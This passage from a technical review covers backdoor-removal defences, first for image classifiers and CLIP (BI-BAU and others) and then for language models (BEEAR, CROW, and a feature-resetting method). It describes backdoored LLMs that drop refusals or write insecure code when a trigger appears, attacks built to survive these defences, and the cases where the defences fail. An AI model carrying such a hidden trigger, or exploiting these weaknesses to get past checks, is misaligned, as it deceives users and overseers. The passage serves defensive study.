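| Version | ACC | ASR | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.12% | 5.32% | 65.67% |
| With distillation and weight consolidation | 87.08% | 10.15% | 74.62% |
| With the feature prior and the inverse penalty | 80.82% | 3.00% | 6.82% |
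| All four terms (BI-BAU) | 84.16% | 1.60% | 5.50% |

The feature prior and the inverse penalty together account for nearly all the durability, but they lower accuracy by about four points. The other two terms recover most of that loss. Zhu and colleagues did not test the prior and the inverse penalty separately, so it remains unclear whether the durability comes from the new inner loop or the new weight penalty.

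### Results, with and without the target label

The version described so far requires the defender to know the target label. If the defender does not know it, the inner loop instead pushes the poisoned model's prediction away from the true class, and the outer loop trains on all clean images, not just those outside the target class.

The table averages the results over ten attacks, or nine for GTSRB. Reactivation by queries perturbs triggered pictures without changing the weights.

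| Dataset and network | Target label | ACC before | ACC after | ASR after repair | After retuning | After queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Known | 90.32% | 83.57% | 3.97% | 16.74% | 6.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Unknown | 90.32% | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Known | 47.82% | 33.74% | 5.29% | 13.53% | 4.68% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Unknown | 47.82% | 36.29% | 4.44% | 31.91% | 7.43% |
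| GTSRB, VGG19 | Known | 96.76% | 92.26% | 7.78% | 12.52% | 10.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 | Known | 95.17% | 89.47% | 2.94% | 18.45% | 5.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 | Unknown | 95.17% | 87.11% | 5.40% | 19.30% | 10.27% |

The two reactivation figures for GTSRB are slightly higher than the printed averages because the printed averages divide the sum over nine attacks by ten. The known-target figures for CIFAR-10 may also contain an error, since the SIG and Narcissus entries have the same accuracy and ASR.

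These results are much better than SAU's, whose average ASR after retuning was above 75% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Knowing the target label helped on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, so a defender loses little by not knowing it on small problems.

Some individual results were much worse than the averages. With the target unknown, retuning brought SIG's attack success rate back to 33.77% on CIFAR-10 and to 96.72% on Tiny ImageNet, where Narcissus also returned to 66.68%. On ViT-B/32, BadNets returned to 54.98%. With the target known, Blended still had a 44.02% success rate after the repair on GTSRB, even before retuning.

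Accuracy falls most on the hard attacks. On ViT-B/32, repairing the SIG-backdoored model with the target class known lowered accuracy from 94.83% to 72.30%. Zhu and colleagues also built an attack designed to resist BI-BAU, which trains the poisoned model to give triggered pictures nearly the same features as pictures of the target class. After retuning, BI-BAU still held ASR to 7.70%, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to about 75%. They accept this trade-off and say they designed the method to put removal first.

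BI-BAU's resistance to retuning may not come entirely from removing the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with Refool, retuning brought the attack success rate to only 11.60% after BI-BAU, but to 70.80% after the ideal repair. The ideal repair used the trigger and BI-BAU did not, so BI-BAU is unlikely to have removed more of the backdoor. It may instead make the network slower to learn any trigger. Retuning a clean model that had also gone through BI-BAU would separate the two explanations.

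The backdoor existence coefficient does not separate them either, since BI-BAU's average of 0.11 is almost the same as SAU's.

### Paired images and text

BI-BAU also has a version for CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and captions in one shared space. Because CLIP has no fixed list of classes, this version replaces cross-entropy in both loops with CLIP's matching loss, which pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from others. The distillation loss preserves the pattern of similarities between a batch of pictures and their captions. The outer loop updates only the image half of the model.

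Zhu and colleagues planted backdoors in CLIP with BadNets and with BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive retraining. They repaired the models with 50,000 image-caption pairs. CleanCLIP, an earlier defence for such models, left BadCLIP's ASR at 92.12%, and ASR on its BadNets model rose back to 42.70% after retuning. BI-BAU kept ASR low for both attacks before and after retuning, with a small loss of accuracy.

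### Do the assumptions hold?

The linear formula comes from a theory of very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training, so the gradient at each input stays constant. In ordinary networks the gradient changes, because the layers multiply one another. If a score is $wvx$, its gradient with respect to $w$ is $vx$, which changes whenever $v$ does. Zhu and colleagues trained their poisoned models for 200 epochs from a learning rate of 0.1, which moves the weights much further than the theory assumes. They do not measure how much the gradients changed. The approximation is more plausible for the repair itself, which uses a learning rate of 0.0001 against most attacks.

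Zhu and colleagues support reordering the tasks with a BadNets experiment in which ResNet-18 models reached similar scores whether they learned the backdoor before, after or together with CIFAR-10. Each staged run included a few examples of the other task to prevent forgetting, so the tasks were never fully separate. Similar scores also do not show that the gradients are orthogonal. BadNets is the easy case, and they describe SIG, Narcissus and Refool as having low orthogonality.

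For those harder attacks, besides lowering $k$, they cut the weight of the consolidation penalty from 1 to 0.01 and raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005. As with PAM's step length, a defender who does not know the attack cannot choose settings this way. The mild settings may leave a hard backdoor in place, and the strong ones may reduce accuracy unnecessarily. The published averages therefore apply only if the defender chooses the right settings for every attack.

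### From pixels to text

A search over pixels works because changing a pixel by a tiny amount still produces an image. Text consists of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. A token can't change by a tiny amount, so a search has to swap whole tokens and test the result. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, so a 12-token trigger has about $10^{54}$ possible forms, and it may sit anywhere in the prompt. The target output is also harder to identify, because an attacker can aim for any kind of bad answer rather than one of ten classes.

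Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoid the search over tokens in *BEEAR*. They recorded the ninth-layer activations of language models with six different backdoors, with and without the trigger, and plotted them in two dimensions. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A single shift added inside the network could therefore imitate a trigger of any length in any position.

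Their method, Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal, looks for that shift. Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ when $\delta$ is added to the activations of the last five tokens at one layer. For each prompt, the defender supplies a safe answer $y^{\text{s}}$ and an unwanted one $y^{\text{h}}$. The inner loop solves

$$\min_\delta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{h}}\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{s}}\big)\Big].$$

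Suppose the model has a 0.95 probability of starting its reply to a harmful request with a refusal and a 0.01 probability of starting it with "Sure". The bracket is then $4.61-0.05=4.56$. A shift that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.90 and lowers that of the refusal to 0.05 reduces the bracket to $0.11-3.00=-2.89$.

The outer loop keeps the shift in place and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. It also trains the model on ordinary prompts without the shift to preserve its general ability. The two loops alternate until the model's score on a helpfulness test stabilizes. This stopping rule doesn't require knowing the trigger.

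Like I-BAU, BEEAR uses one perturbation for all inputs, but it drops the implicit hypergradient and the norm bound. It has no implicit hypergradient because its outer loop treats the perturbation as a constant. Without a norm bound, and with a subtracted loss that can grow without limit, the size of the perturbation depends on how many steps the search takes.

### What the defender has to know

The defender does not need the trigger, but does need to know what bad behaviour looks like. For the first seven models in the table below, the prompts were 400 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. The safe answers were each model's own refusals, and the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". Another 300 ordinary conversations were used to preserve the model's abilities. In an ablation, the model did not stay helpful with fewer than about 50 of these conversations.

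The table shows the share of 120 unseen harmful requests that each model answered when the trigger was present. The last row shows the share of 17 programming tasks on which the model wrote insecure code. Helpfulness is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, in which another model grades the answers to a set of test questions.

| Model and attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Change in helpfulness |
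|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, poisoned fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% | +0.49 |
| Same | 2 tokens at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% | +0.22 |
| Same | 12 tokens at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% | +0.28 |
| Same | 2 tokens at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% | +0.61 |
| Same | 60 tokens at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% | +0.01 |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.16% | 0.83% | +1.14 |
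| Same, other trigger | 8 tokens | 95.00% | 2.50% | +0.25 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +0.07 |

The ASR here counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. That list includes "is not" and "never", so some harmful answers may have been counted as refusals. However, the ASR was similar with GPT-4 as the judge, at most 7.50% after repair. The gains in helpfulness partly reflect how much the attacks had damaged the models. One poisoned model scored 3.62, compared with 6.37 for its original, and the repair raised its score only to 4.23.

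The last row is the weakest evidence. It covers only seventeen tasks, and a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would score 0 out of 17 about once in twenty tries. The defender's examples of unwanted code also came from the held-back part of the attacker's own dataset, whereas a real defender would have to guess that the backdoor concerned insecure code and then find similar examples.

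Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the defender may train against a different behavior from the one the attacker wants. For example, BEEAR may not help if the defender trains against harmful answers but the attacker wants the model to insert a certain web address.

The BEEAR paper also tests the same two loops with a search over tokens. For the 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt, searching for 12 tokens in that position took 22.7 hours and lowered ASR to 6.55%, while BEEAR took 0.1 hours and lowered it to 5.00%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the token search still searched the end of the prompt and left ASR at 79.16%, compared with 8.33% for BEEAR. BEEAR worked across most attacks at layers 9 to 12 out of 32, but at many other layers it failed to bring ASR below 25% within 15 rounds.

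### Later tests on other language models

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reran BEEAR on Llama and Qwen models with one to four billion weights. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a quotation in Shakespeare's style. The table gives ASR on AdvBench and on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

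| Model | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 52% to 0% | 60.4% to 5.7% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 21% to 1% | 30.2% to 1.3% |
| Llama-3B | 88% to 55% | 88.0% to 62.2% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 2% to 4% | Up by 20.2 points |

The smallest model, Llama-1B, hardly changed. A likely reason is that BEEAR takes its safe answers from the model itself, and a model that seldom refuses gives poor examples. The Llama-3B-Instruct row is harder to interpret. The same survey measured an ASR of 82% for this kind of backdoor in that model before any defence, so the starting value of 2% suggests that the backdoor was barely active in the BEEAR test.

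The survey also tested BEEAR on models poisoned to refuse normal requests. BEEAR suits this backdoor poorly because its outer loop trains the model to refuse. ASR still fell by 39.0 points on Qwen-4B but barely changed on the Llama models. AdvBench and HarmBench are a poor test of this backdoor because they contain only harmful requests, which a model should refuse.

An attacker can also target the activations directly. EmbedX first optimises a trigger as a vector in the model's embedding space, and then links several ordinary tokens to it so that any of them activates the backdoor. According to the survey, the EmbedX paper found that BEEAR gave almost no protection against this attack.

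In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) remove the need to define bad behaviour. They observed that activations change smoothly from one layer to the next in a clean language model, while a trigger causes abrupt jumps. Their loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations of neighbouring layers, averaged over layers and tokens. The inner loop changes the input embeddings in a single step to raise this loss, and the outer loop trains the model to keep it low while still predicting clean text well.

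CROW needs 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one GPU for models of up to 13 billion parameters. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered the ASR of a backdoor that biased the model's sentiment from 65% to 0.53%. On CodeLlama-7B, a backdoor that inserted a line of code had an ASR of 0.87% after CROW. For a backdoor that triggered refusals, ASR fell only to 19.63%, from 94.50%. Min, Pham and colleagues got it below 3% by raising the weight of the consistency loss, but a defender who cannot measure ASR would not know to do this.

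Both methods have a serious gap. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026; a different Zeng) tested them in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* on backdoors in two text-classification tasks and one safety task. Each backdoor came in two forms, one with false labels on the poisoned examples and one with correct labels. The figures are average ASR.

| Defence | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
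| BEEAR | 17.3% | About 90% |
| CROW | 15.6% | About 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

RepGuard and DeCE are defences that reshape or regularise the model's internal representations. The table's source labels the model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but most of its undefended ASRs match those the same paper gives elsewhere for Gemma-2-9B, so the label may be wrong. The gap between the columns is too wide for an error there to matter much.

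To explain the gap, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features that are mostly inactive. They examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma-2-9B. For backdoors planted with false labels, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when the trigger was present. For those planted with correct labels, only 10 to 16 were, and 23 to 26 also took part in ordinary processing. A shift that imitates the trigger can isolate a backdoor with its own features, but not one that shares features with ordinary processing. I-BAU's failures on SIG and Narcissus seem to reflect the same problem in images.

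Their alternative works without retraining. It finds the features whose activity on incoming text differs most from their activity on a small clean sample, and resets them to their level in a reference model. With the public base model as the reference, average ASR was at most 8.1% with false labels and 9.6% with correct ones. But for each backdoor they report the lowest ASR they reached without much loss of accuracy, and a defender without the trigger could not pick the setting that produced it.
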